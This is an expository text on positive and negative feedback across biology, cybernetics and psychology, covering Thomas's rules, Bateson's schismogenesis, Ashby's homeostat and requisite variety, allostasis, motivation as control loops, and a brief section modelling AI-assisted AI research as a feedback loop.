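The first rule is easy to see with a single variable, *x*. A steady state is a value of *x* at which its rate of change is zero. If a rise in *x* always lowers that rate, the rate can pass through zero only once. A second steady state therefore requires a range in which the rate rises with *x*, so that *x* promotes its own growth. In the protein switch, this range runs from 0.22 to 1.2.

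Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, proved the first rule for differential equations with any number of variables. He showed that if a system has no positive loops, after an arbitrarily small adjustment no two of its states have the same rates of change, so all the rates can be zero in at most one state. He relied on a theorem from economics, which David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido had developed to study when the prices of goods determine the prices of the inputs used to produce them.

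The loop has to be positive only in some states, since a gene can promote another gene at one concentration and suppress it at a different one. The proof requires the steady states to be isolated in a precise mathematical sense and the range of possible states to have no hard edge. Soulé gave an exception for each requirement. In the first, every point on a line is a steady state although the system has no positive loop. In the second, there are two steady states at the edge where one variable is zero, which matters for chemistry because concentrations can't be negative.

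*Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) proves the second rule for networks whose variables move between a few separate levels, one variable at a time. Mathematicians have also proved it for stable oscillations in systems of differential equations whose links never change sign. In these systems the negative loop must contain at least two variables, because a single variable whose rate of change depends only on its present value cannot oscillate.

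Neither rule works in reverse. If the 2.5 in the protein equation becomes 1.8, the loop gain still exceeds one for some values of *x*, but zero is the only steady state left, so the system can no longer switch. *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* points out that whether a positive loop governs a network's behaviour depends on the strength of the interactions.

The first rule is most useful for ruling things out, but it rules out little in chemistry. When two substances react together, more of either uses up the other faster. This mutual inhibition is a positive loop, so a single such reaction is enough to supply one. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) therefore uses stricter tests, which disregard positive loops that come from counting the same reaction twice or from a reaction and its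 reverse.

### Nerve impulses, childbirth and blood clotting

The body uses positive feedback where a partial response would be useless. A resting nerve cell keeps its interior about 70 millivolts below its surroundings. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels in its membrane. Positively charged sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. If the first rise is too small, other currents cancel it and the voltage falls back. If the rise passes a threshold, the voltage shoots up in less than a millisecond.

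Two slower processes end the impulse. The sodium channels shut soon after opening, and potassium channels open and let positive charge out. The nerve cell therefore returns to rest, whereas the protein switch stays on. The delayed negative feedback from these processes also lets a nerve cell fire repeatedly. Under Thomas's second rule, sustained oscillation of this kind requires a negative loop.

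During labour, the baby's head stretches the cervix, the neck of the womb. Nerves signal this stretching to the brain, which releases the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin strengthens the contractions, which push the head harder against the cervix. Birth ends the loop because the head no longer presses on the cervix.

Clotting starts when injured tissue activates platelets, small cell fragments in the blood, which release chemicals that activate more platelets. A clot that kept growing would block the vessel, so the body limits its growth. Flowing blood carries the activating chemicals away from the wound, and other substances in the blood disable them. Thrombin, one of the main clotting enzymes, promotes its own production but also helps activate one of its inhibitors along healthy vessel walls. Later, a different enzyme dissolves the clot. When these limits fail, clots can form in healthy vessels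 and cause death.

### Maruyama's second cybernetics

Early cybernetics was mostly a science of regulation. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) argued that it had neglected loops that amplify deviations, even though these create much of the structure in nature and society. He called the process that amplifies deviations morphogenesis, or the making of form, and the process that counteracts them morphostasis. By "second" he meant that his cybernetics was of a different kind from Wiener's, so later articles on a "third" and a "fourth" cybernetics misunderstood the term.

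Maruyama's main example is a city on a uniform plain. A farmer happens to settle at one spot, and others follow. Someone opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, and a food stand opens beside it. The village that grows there makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms appear around it, and their needs bring industry. A historian who looked for a geographical reason for the city's location would find none, since any spot would have done. The first farmer's choice also explains little of the city's growth. Maruyama concluded that similar conditions can produce dissimilar results, even in a world without chance, because the loop can turn a negligible difference into a large one.

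The story shows how a positive loop can build something, though it is a thought experiment and real plains have rivers and roads. It also fits the economist Gunnar Myrdal's earlier argument that in poor countries, low living standards, bad health and inefficient work make one another worse. Maruyama concluded that a planner should push such an economy in the right direction for a while, after which growth would sustain itself. The protein switch also sustains itself after the outside supply ends, if that supply lasts long enough.

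Some of Maruyama's other arguments are weaker. He wanted to explain how genes can hold far less information than a description of the adult body would require, and devised an imaginary organism made of coloured squares. A few rules for when each strip of cells turns left or right produce an intricate pattern after 44 steps. This shows that simple rules can generate complicated forms, but the positive feedback is harder to find, since each strip grows by at most one cell at each end per step, however long it already is. He also treated growing structure as a challenge to the second law of thermodynamics, but that law allows a city or an organism to become more ordered as long as it takes in energy and makes its surroundings less ordered.

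Maruyama recognised that positive feedback rarely acts alone. In his diagram of a growing city, more people bring modernisation, which attracts more migrants. More people also produce more garbage, bacteria and disease, which reduces the population. Modernisation improves sanitation, which reduces disease and so lets the population grow. The two loops that run through modernisation are positive, the garbage loop is negative, and the outcome depends on their relative strengths. The balance can also shift over time. Capital generates more capital until taxes on the profits offset the growth, and a culture may become more different from its neighbours and then settle into its own stable pattern.

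### Bateson's schismogenesis

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described positive feedback between people before cybernetics had a name. Thomassen (2016), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, traces Bateson's term "schismogenesis" to a 1935 article and to *Naven* (1936), his book on the Iatmul people of New Guinea. The term refers to a process in which people's norms of behaviour grow apart because they keep reacting to each other. In symmetrical schismogenesis, both parties behave in the same way, as when each boast provokes a bigger one. In complementary schismogenesis, they behave in opposite ways that fit together, as when one person's bullying makes another more submissive, which encourages more bullying.

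Thomassen objects that schismogenesis involves losing differences as much as creating them. Symmetrical rivals who answer boasts with boasts become more alike, so "growing apart" better describes the complementary form.

The article *Gregory Bateson* quotes Bateson's later remark that "billiard balls do not respond to each other's responses", whereas the parties to an arms race do. If each of two countries answers every extra missile on the other side with 0.8 of its own, the loop gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because this is below 1, the race stops, and a first country that adds 100 missiles ends up with about 278 more than it started with. If each answers with 1.1, the gain is 1.21 and the race runs away. Because the gain is a product, one side's restraint can be enough to prevent a runaway. If one country answers with 1.5 and its rival with 0.6, the gain is 0.9 and the race still stops, although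 the first 100 missiles become 1,000.

How a rival is likely to respond to a country's weakness also depends on the type of escalation. Bateson explained, in a passage reproduced in the online collection *bateson quotes*, that a nation in a symmetrical contest relaxes when it sees that the other is weaker, while a nation that sees the relationship as complementary treats that weakness as an invitation to conquest. Disarming first could therefore either calm a rival or provoke it.

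Bateson thought that mixing the two patterns might restrain both. His 1935 article, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), gives the example of an English squire whose relations with his villagers are mostly complementary. If he plays in the village cricket match even once a year, the brief rivalry may improve those relations disproportionately. This is an observation about manners, and Bateson did not measure the effect. He later used the distinction between the two patterns to explain alcoholism.

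### Whether a positive loop must destroy its system

De Rosnay's claim is false for loop gains below one, where the deviation stops growing without outside control. The protein switch is a less clear counterexample, because the breakdown of the protein is a negative loop, so the positive loop was arguably never left to itself. But if every limit counts as outside control, the claim means little more than that growth continues until something stops it.

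A loop gain above one can't last forever in a finite world, but reaching a limit isn't always harmful. Labour, for example, ends with a birth, and the loop in Maruyama's story built a city where there had been none. In a cytokine storm, however, immune cells release signalling chemicals that activate more immune cells, and the reaction can kill the patient before anything stops it.

De Rosnay's claim that a system needs negative loops to maintain itself over time is better supported. Positive feedback moves the protein switch to its upper state, but the switch stays there only because breakdown outpaces production whenever *x* rises above 2.

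### Research on AI as a feedback loop

Loop gain also matters for AI research now that AI systems help to do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to improve the algorithms further. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which the effect rises when the cause rises by 1 per cent, and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. If human labour and computing power stay fixed, progress accelerates when the strengths of all such loops add up to more than one. If the total is below one, progress continues, but its percentage growth rate falls. Because improvements accumulate, progress does not settle at a fixed level as the sound from a microphone does.

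Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that current AI research is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI systems, to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, and its models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero. That is about 9 per cent a point, or a loop strength of a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the loop weaker, but they also think the return per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Such an acceleration could be brief, because if AI speeds up only some parts of the work, the remaining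 parts come to limit progress, and code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold.

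## Homeostasis and how organisms stay within survivable limits

Labour, clotting and nerve impulses involve brief positive feedback, but the body's chemistry otherwise changes little. People in the Arctic and the Sahara have the same body temperature of about 37 °C and similar amounts of sugar, salt and acid in their blood.

### From Bernard to Cannon

The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) explained this steadiness by distinguishing two environments. *Claude Bernard's route to the isolation of glycogen* quotes his description of an external environment around the animal and an internal one "in which the elements of the tissue live". The internal environment consists of the blood and other fluids that surround the cells. Bernard called its constancy the condition for a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, thinks readers often overlook his point that stability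 must come before independence. For example, a lizard that cools down overnight has to wait for the sun before it can hunt, while a mouse can forage in the cold. Bernard put forward the idea in 1854, and physiologists largely ignored it for fifty years.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the steady states that the body's coordinated reactions maintain. He chose a Greek root that means "similar" rather than "same" because he had in mind a condition that varies a little. *Stratodynamics* (2026) describes his scheme as one in which sensors detect a variable, and when it crosses a threshold, organs or tissues act to bring it back, so that it stays within a range. Comparisons with thermostats and their set points came later, when physiologists borrowed the language of engineering.

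### How the body regulates blood glucose

After an overnight fast, a healthy adult has about 4 to 5.5 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood. At 5 millimoles per litre, five litres of blood hold about 4.5 grams of glucose, roughly a teaspoonful. A slice of bread supplies about three times as much, so one slice could quadruple the level if nothing opposed the rise.

The main sensors of blood glucose are the beta cells of the pancreas. When blood glucose rises, more of it enters these cells and they burn more. This closes potassium channels in their membranes, positive charge builds up inside, and calcium channels open. The incoming calcium makes the cells release the hormone insulin. Insulin makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver store it as glycogen, the substance Bernard isolated. Blood glucose usually peaks below 7.8 mmol/L after a meal and returns to its earlier level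 within two or three hours.

When glucose falls, other responses begin one after another.

| Glucose (millimoles per litre) | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| About 4.5 | The beta cells release less insulin |
| About 3.8 | The pancreas releases glucagon, which makes the liver break down glycogen into glucose; adrenaline also rises |
| About 3 | The person trembles, sweats, feels hungry and begins to think less clearly |
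| Far below 3 | Seizures, coma and death can follow |

The body has at least two negative feedback loops for glucose. A rise in glucose increases insulin, which lowers glucose. It also reduces glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so glucose falls. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the beta cells, which make insulin, and so broken the first loop. The patient closes it again by measuring glucose and injecting insulin.

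### Essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) sought a definition of survival that relied only on measurement. He proposed that each species has essential variables, and that an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes none of them outside certain limits. These variables are closely linked, so a large change in one sooner or later brings large changes in the others. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing will soon stop, its temperature will fall to that of the room and bacteria will multiply in its tissues.

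Ashby thought an experimenter could find the variables that matter most to an animal's survival by disturbing the animal in different ways. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 does no serious harm, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is quickly fatal. The line between important and unimportant variables isn't sharp, but Ashby needed only a rough order of importance. Blood glucose ranks high. Insulin can rise severalfold after a meal without harm, and its changes help keep glucose within limits.

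Evolution can supply a fixed reflex such as coughing, but animals also learn. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or nearly walk into it. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby asked what kind of machine could change its own behaviour until that behaviour kept its essential variables within limits.

### The homeostat and ultrastability

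Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate his answer. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The unit turns this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre and sends it to coils around all four magnets. Each magnet therefore turns in response to all four deviations.

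If the water provides enough friction, the deviation *x*₁ of the first magnet changes roughly according to

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄,

and the other three magnets follow similar equations. Each *a* is the strength of one connection. One control sets its sign and another its size, so the sixteen connections have 32 settings. With some settings, all four magnets return to the centre after a push. With others, they run away.

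Ashby could set the connections by hand or let a stepping switch in each unit set them. Each switch had 25 positions, whose electrical values he had taken from a published table of random numbers, so the four switches offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved its unit's switch to the next position. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

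The homeostat had a fast loop and a slow loop. The fast loop ran through the magnets and currents and corrected small pushes if the connections were suitable. The slow loop started only when a magnet, which stood for an essential variable, moved too far from the centre. It then changed the connections until the fast loop could bring the magnet back. Ashby called a system with both loops ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes the same arrangement as an ordinary regulator for one type of disturbance that can reorganise itself to deal with another. In the homeostat, the fast loop corrected a push on a magnet, while a reversed wire required the slow loop.

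Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the control surfaces backwards, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other connections until it found some that levelled the plane.

### A run with two units

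In one of Ashby's recorded runs, only units 1 and 2 were connected. He controlled the connection from 1 to 2 by hand, while the stepping switch in unit 1 controlled the connection from 2 to 1. The table gives the sign of each connection, which follows from how the magnets moved and from the sign rule.

| Event | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Loop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | − | + | Negative | Magnets return after a push |
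| Ashby reverses the first connection | + | + | Positive | Runaway past the limit |
| Switch moves once | + | − | Negative | Magnets return |
| Ashby reverses the first connection again | − | − | Positive | Runaway past the limit |
| Switch moves three times | − | + | Negative | Magnets return |

After Ashby's first reversal, the first new switch position happened to work. After the second, the switch passed through two unsuitable positions before it reached one that worked. Each time, the machine compensated for the reversal even though it could detect only that a magnet had moved too far, not the reversal itself.

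Ashby also tested the homeostat with a complication he hadn't thought of when he built it. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches moved until they reached a stable combination. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new connections kept it stable only with the fibre in place.

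### Whether brains work this way

Ashby argued that animals are ultrastable too. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When a biologist directed a stream of coloured grains at one, it bent aside. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the currents that draw in its food, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Like the homeostat, it kept changing its behaviour until the irritation stopped. But it usually tried these reactions in the same order, whereas Ashby's definition of trial and error required each new trial to have no special relation to the last.

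Ashby's evidence from surgery is more impressive. A surgeon swapped the attachments of two muscles on a monkey's eyeball, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. The brain had compensated for a reversed connection, as the homeostat did, but the result doesn't show that the brain searched at random. A brain that calculated a correction from its errors would have succeeded too. Ashby admitted that there was almost no direct evidence for components in the nervous system that behaved like his switches.

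An ultrastable system also needs a warning before its essential variables reach their limits. Ashby cited the case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child, she had broken an arm without complaint and crawled on rocks until the skin came off her hands and knees. Several times, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The damage did not change her behaviour, because she lacked the pain that normally comes before serious injury.

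### What the homeostat could not do

The homeostat searched blindly for a stable setting. A setting that had nearly worked gave no clue about which to try next, and the machine was either stable or not, without the gradual improvement of a puppy learning to walk. It also usually lost an old solution when it found a new one, so if earlier conditions returned, it had to start the search again.

The machine also could not avoid sudden dangers. If one position of the magnets had released a powerful spring, it would have moved into that position without slowing down. Animals share this weakness to some extent, which is why traps work.

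The most serious problem was how long a machine would take to find suitable settings for all its parts. If each part has an even chance of finding one in any given second, the average wait depends on whether the parts can keep suitable settings once they reach them.

| Number of parts | All must succeed in the same second | Each starts when the one before has succeeded | All search at once and keep what they find |
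| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | About 4 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | About 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 33 minutes | About 11 seconds |

Ashby used an example with 1,000 parts. He printed shorter times for the two quicker methods, but they don't follow from his assumptions. A fully connected homeostat resembles the slowest method because changing one part disturbs all the others. Four units can find a stable setting this way, but a brain with billions of cells cannot.

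Ashby concluded that a brain must consist of parts that are partly independent, so that it can solve one problem without undoing its solution to another. He compared the brain to a crystal, which could never form if all its molecules had to fall into place at the same moment. But the parts can't be completely independent, since a driver has to coordinate hands and feet. In the rest of his book, Ashby looks for an arrangement between complete dependence and complete independence.

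Di Paolo described one such arrangement in 2000, in a robot that steered towards lights. He treated the activity of each artificial neuron as an essential variable, and a neuron whose activity left its range changed its own connections. When he swapped the robot's left and right visual inputs, it adapted without searching through every combination of connections in the network.

### The law of requisite variety

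*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) considers how many different responses a regulator needs, however it finds them. Suppose an animal's surroundings can change its temperature by any whole number of degrees from −2 to +3, and the animal can warm itself by 2 degrees, cool itself by 2 or do nothing. The table shows the final deviation for each combination, with the best response in bold.

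| Disturbance | Warm by 2 | Do nothing | Cool by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | **0** | −2 | −4 |
| −1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 0 | 2 | **0** | −2 |
| +1 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| +2 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| +3 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

By choosing well, the animal reduces six possible disturbances to two outcomes, 0 and 1. It cannot reduce them to one. Within each column all the numbers differ, so a given outcome can occur at most once per column. Three responses can therefore bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, and six disturbances leave at least two outcomes. In general, if no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

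number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. The law sets a minimum number of distinct outcomes, which a regulator may not be able to reach. If the animal loses the ability to cool itself, the minimum is three outcomes, but the fewest it can achieve in this table is four.

The width of the survivable range matters as much as the number of responses. Three responses are enough if the animal can survive a deviation of either 0 or 1, but it needs six if it can survive only 0.

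Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall without any matching response. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Buffers also reduce variety. Life Lines' *historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019) gives the example of hair, which slows heat loss. If an animal's fur blocked every disturbance of 1 degree or less, three of the rows above would have the same outcome when the animal did nothing.

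But this does not refute the law, which applies only when different disturbances have different outcomes under the same response, and fur prevents that. The bacterium is also less limited than it looks, since ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences. The slogan "only variety can destroy variety" is too broad, though, because it leaves out the condition about outcomes.

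In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant extended this work with a theorem that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In the table, the choice to warm, wait or cool matches whether the disturbance is cold, mild or hot, which makes it a very crude model of the weather. The Cybernetics Society's website even applies the theorem to a piece of furniture, whose internal stresses supposedly give it a model of itself, but the word "model" explains little when used that broadly.

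### Whether the body has set points

Glucose can hold steady even if the body has no set point for it. Suppose the pancreas releases *G* − 3 units of insulin when glucose is at *G*, and *I* units of insulin bring glucose to 7 − *I*. Both conditions hold only when glucose is 5 and insulin is 2. The system opposes any change from these levels, but nothing in the pancreas is set to 5. Its only fixed value is 3, the glucose level at which it starts releasing insulin.

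If the tissues become half as sensitive to insulin, glucose settles at about 5.7 instead of 5, whereas an integral controller with a set point of 5 would bring it back to 5.

*Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* (2018) challenges the common view that each person's body keeps blood glucose and calcium at set points, using evidence of how levels vary together across a population. This evidence is indirect, because comparing people does not show how one person's body responds to a disturbance. But it is useful here because a steady level in one person could result from either a set point or a balance of opposing processes.

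Steven Byrnes, in *Re SMTM*, makes a similar argument about hunger. Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, was responding to a series of blog posts that explained the mind as a collection of thermostat-like controllers. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. They are called AgRP/NPY neurons after two of the chemicals they release. Several signals affect them:

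- An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which excites them.
- A full gut releases peptide YY, which inhibits them.
- Fat cells release leptin, which also inhibits them.

When these neurons are active, food becomes more attractive and the person probably feels hungry. The neurons also affect pain tolerance and reduce the heat the body produces without shivering. Byrnes explains that near starvation, a slightly low temperature is worth accepting to save energy.

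Eating reduces ghrelin and raises peptide YY within hours, and over weeks it adds fat, which raises leptin. All three changes make the neurons less active, which reduces eating. This is negative feedback, but Byrnes doubts that the system has a set point, a comparator (a part that subtracts the measured value from the set point) or an error signal, except in a loose sense.

For example, suppose the neurons' activity is 10 plus ghrelin, minus peptide YY, minus leptin, in made-up units. A lean person who has just eaten might have an activity of 10 + 1 − 4 − 2 = 5. A heavier person who hasn't eaten for hours might have 10 + 4 − 1 − 8 = 5. The activity is the same although their stomach contents and fat stores differ, so it cannot measure how far either quantity is from a target.

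It is hard to find anything in this system that corresponds to a thermostat's dial. An engineer could call the weighted sum the measured variable, and the activity at which a person neither gains nor loses weight its set point, but one could invent a set point in this way for almost any balance, including the ball in the valley. The system does resemble familiar controllers in some ways. For example, fat stores add up the difference between energy eaten and energy used, so leptin acts a little like an integral term.

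### Allostasis

In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word "allostasis", meaning "stability through change". They argued that the body often changes the levels it maintains to suit the demands it expects. Arterial pressure is an example. When a resting adult's pressure rises above its usual level, stretch sensors in the arteries set off a reflex that slows the heart and widens blood vessels. Holding pressure at the resting level during a run would deprive the muscles of blood, so the brain raises the level that the reflex maintains as soon as exercise begins, and sometimes before.

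Anticipation can greatly reduce errors, but it helps only if the predictions are right often enough. The heater with a loop gain of −4 cut a 10-degree disturbance to 2 degrees. If a forecast allows the controller to cancel 8 of the 10 degrees in advance, feedback reduces the remaining 2 to 0.4. But if the forecast is wrong and the disturbance never comes, the advance correction causes an 8-degree disturbance, which feedback reduces to 1.6.

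*Allostasis in health and food addiction* (De Ridder, Manning and colleagues, 2016) lists further advantages. The body can remember errors and use them to avoid later ones, and organs that share resources need less spare capacity. During exercise, for example, blood moves from the gut to the muscles, so the heart doesn't have to supply both fully.

The word "allostasis" has also acquired other meanings. Howlett and Paulus write that allostatic processes start when a disturbance overwhelms ordinary homeostasis. That description does not fit a runner whose blood pressure rises before a race, because nothing has overwhelmed homeostasis at that point. Other researchers have used the word for harmful changes, such as those in drug dependence.

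### Whether allostasis replaces homeostasis

Sterling and Eyer presented allostasis as a new paradigm. They thought the purpose of regulation was to meet the demands of life, and that constancy was often the wrong aim. This view affects how high blood pressure should be treated. If the pressure is high because a regulator has failed, it makes sense to force it down. But if the brain has raised it to meet years of stress, a drug may have to work against the body's own regulation, and reducing the stress may be better. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* also treats homeostasis and allostasis as two paradigms, and its title compares the change with the one Copernicus began in astronomy.

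Defenders of homeostasis see allostasis as less of a departure from it. Billman calls homeostasis the central organising principle of physiology. Life Lines counts anticipation as one of its ordinary mechanisms, as when the sight of food makes the body release digestive enzymes. De Ridder and colleagues say that homeostasis only responds to events while allostasis predicts them, but they describe allostasis as an elaboration of homeostasis.

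The disagreement depends partly on what homeostasis is supposed to keep constant. Cannon allowed steady states to vary, and Ashby required only that essential variables stay within limits. A runner's blood pressure can rise so that the oxygen supply to the brain and muscles doesn't fall too low. This contradicts homeostasis if the term means holding every variable at one fixed value by reacting to errors, but not if it means what Cannon and Ashby described. Ashby's slow loop already changed how the fast loop worked, but by blind trial after a variable had crossed a limit, while allostasis relies on prediction.

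Allostasis also needs negative feedback, both to hold a variable near its new level and to correct wrong predictions. It is therefore better to see allostasis as an extension of homeostasis, though it does replace the idea that the body's set points never change.

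## Motivation explained as a set of control loops

A reflex can raise a runner's blood pressure, but it can't replace lost water, so a dehydrated animal has to find water and drink it. Drinking, like the reflex, brings a variable back into its normal range, so thirst might be the error signal of a control loop that runs through the outside world. Several writers have tried to explain much of motivation in this way, but they differ over what the loops control and how many can share one body.

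### Controlling what one perceives

William T. Powers began applying engineers' control theory to living things in the 1950s, and he and two colleagues published the basic principles in 1960. In his perceptual control theory, organisms control what they perceive by varying their behaviour as needed.

When a driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a gusty day, the driver's hands move constantly while the view through the windscreen hardly changes. The driver steers to cancel the difference between where the car appears to be and where the driver wants it, as a thermostat does with temperature. This doesn't require sensing the wind, but a psychologist who recorded only the gusts and the hand movements might mistake each gust for a stimulus that triggers a response.

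A thermostat's owner chooses its set point, but a driver's set point comes from inside the driver, so a researcher has to infer it. In Powers's method, the researcher guesses which variable the driver controls, disturbs it gently and checks whether the driver's actions cancel the disturbance. If a gust that would otherwise push the car a metre sideways moves it only 5 centimetres because the driver steers against it, the driver is probably controlling the car's position in the lane. The position the car keeps returning to gives the set point.

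Powers arranged these loops in a hierarchy, in which the error in one loop adjusts the set points of the loops below it. For example, a person who feels cold may decide to close a window. That decision changes where the feet should be, which changes how far each leg muscle should stretch.

The theory's best-known evidence comes from tracking tasks, in which a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on an unpredictably moving target. In the simplest model, the cursor moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the gap between them. If the gain is 5 per second and the model updates every tenth of a second, each update removes half the gap, as in the regulator with *k* = 0.5 in the earlier table. With a short delay for perception, a model of this kind reproduces a person's cursor movements to within about 4 per cent of their range.

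The fit is impressive for a model that takes three lines of arithmetic, but the experimenter supplied the goal. The result supports Powers's account of how people pursue a goal once they have one. It provides little evidence about where goals come from, or what happens when a person is hungry and tired at the same time.

### Governors and votes

*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), by a pseudonymous group of bloggers called Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes that the mind contains many "governors", control loops that each track one variable and influence behaviour. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), the group explained that they came to the idea through research on obesity, where many scientists think the body defends a set point for weight.

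The thirst governor, for example, tracks the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, which in humans stays at about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Drinking returns the concentration to this range and reduces thirst to zero. Slime Mold Time Mold conclude that the concentration is the measured variable and thirst is the error signal. They define an emotion as any conscious error signal that drives behaviour, so the term covers hunger, pain and the need to urinate as well as fear, shame and anger. Feelings of heat and cold come from two separate governors, partly because, as Powers argued, a comparator made of neurons can register an error in only one direction. A sick person can also feel hot and cold at once.

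Happiness isn't an emotion by this definition, because people don't try to reduce it to zero. It follows when a governor's error shrinks, with larger or more sudden corrections producing more of it, and then fades. If it halves each day, a person whose corrections add 100 points a day will approach 200, while someone too comfortable to gain more than 20 a day will approach 40. Slime Mold Time Mold use this model to explain why the idle rich can find life empty. They suggest that the brain uses the level of happiness to judge whether its present habits are working or whether it should try something new.

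Since one body can't do everything at once, Slime Mold Time Mold suppose that governors vote for and against possible actions. For example, a full bladder in the middle of the night might give 30 votes to getting up, while warmth and tiredness give 20 each to staying in bed, so the person stays. An hour later the bladder's vote has risen to 60, and the person gets up. An action also has to win by a clear margin. If drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person dithers and misses the bus.

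Slime Mold Time Mold admit that their account is more a sketch than a theory. They don't know how an error turns into votes, or whether a governor with 100 votes must divide them among the actions it supports. Nobody can yet measure a governor's error directly, so they propose making two drives compete instead. They cite an experiment in which fourteen men ate about 1,500 calories of pizza when asked to stop once comfortably full, and over 3,000 when asked to continue until they couldn't manage another bite. In their explanation, a wish to please the researchers kept the men eating in the second case until fullness outvoted it. That may be right, but the account could have fitted almost any pair of figures, because the strengths of hunger, fullness and the wish to please can all be adjusted.

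Slime Mold Time Mold's sketch includes a "gate" that blocks weak votes, so that a slightly hungry person doesn't leave the house for a meal. Byrnes replies in *Re SMTM* that no gate is necessary, because going out takes effort and slight hunger doesn't outweigh it. The two explanations make different predictions when food takes no effort to reach. A gate should stop a slightly hungry person from eating nuts out of a bowl beside them, whereas on Byrnes's view even slight hunger could be enough to make them eat.

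### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave a more exact version in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning, in which a learner discovers by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Reinforcement learning does not specify what makes something rewarding. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed in the 1940s that things are rewarding when they reduce a bodily need, and Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a formula.

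They call the overall distance of the body's variables from their set points the drive, *D*. If *h* is the body's present state and an outcome such as a meal changes it to *h′*, then

reward = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h′*).

Suppose hunger is the only need and the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal worth 2 units then has these effects.

| Units short before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
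| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is a large reward to a hungry eater and a punishment to one already at the set point. A meal of *k* units gives a reward of *k*(2*s* − *k*) when the eater is *s* units short, so it is rewarding only if it is less than twice the shortfall.

The curve also makes the eater cautious. With a shortfall of 4 units, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12. A coin toss between nothing and a meal of 4 units provides the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 0 or 16, an average of 8. Keramati and Gutkin see a biological reason for avoiding such gambles, since a rare large deviation can kill while frequent small ones do not.

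For several needs, their general formula raises each shortfall to a power *n*, adds the results and takes the *m*-th root:

*D* = (Σ |*h*\*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where *h*\*ᵢ is the set point of variable *i* and *h*ᵢ its present value. The squared distance has *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, which makes the needs independent of one another. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the numbers in the table stay the same for an eater who is only hungry. But if the eater is also 4 units short of water, the first meal lowers the drive from about 22.6 to 16.5, and its reward falls from 12 to about 6. The formula thus reproduces the finding that one strong need makes the satisfaction of others less rewarding.

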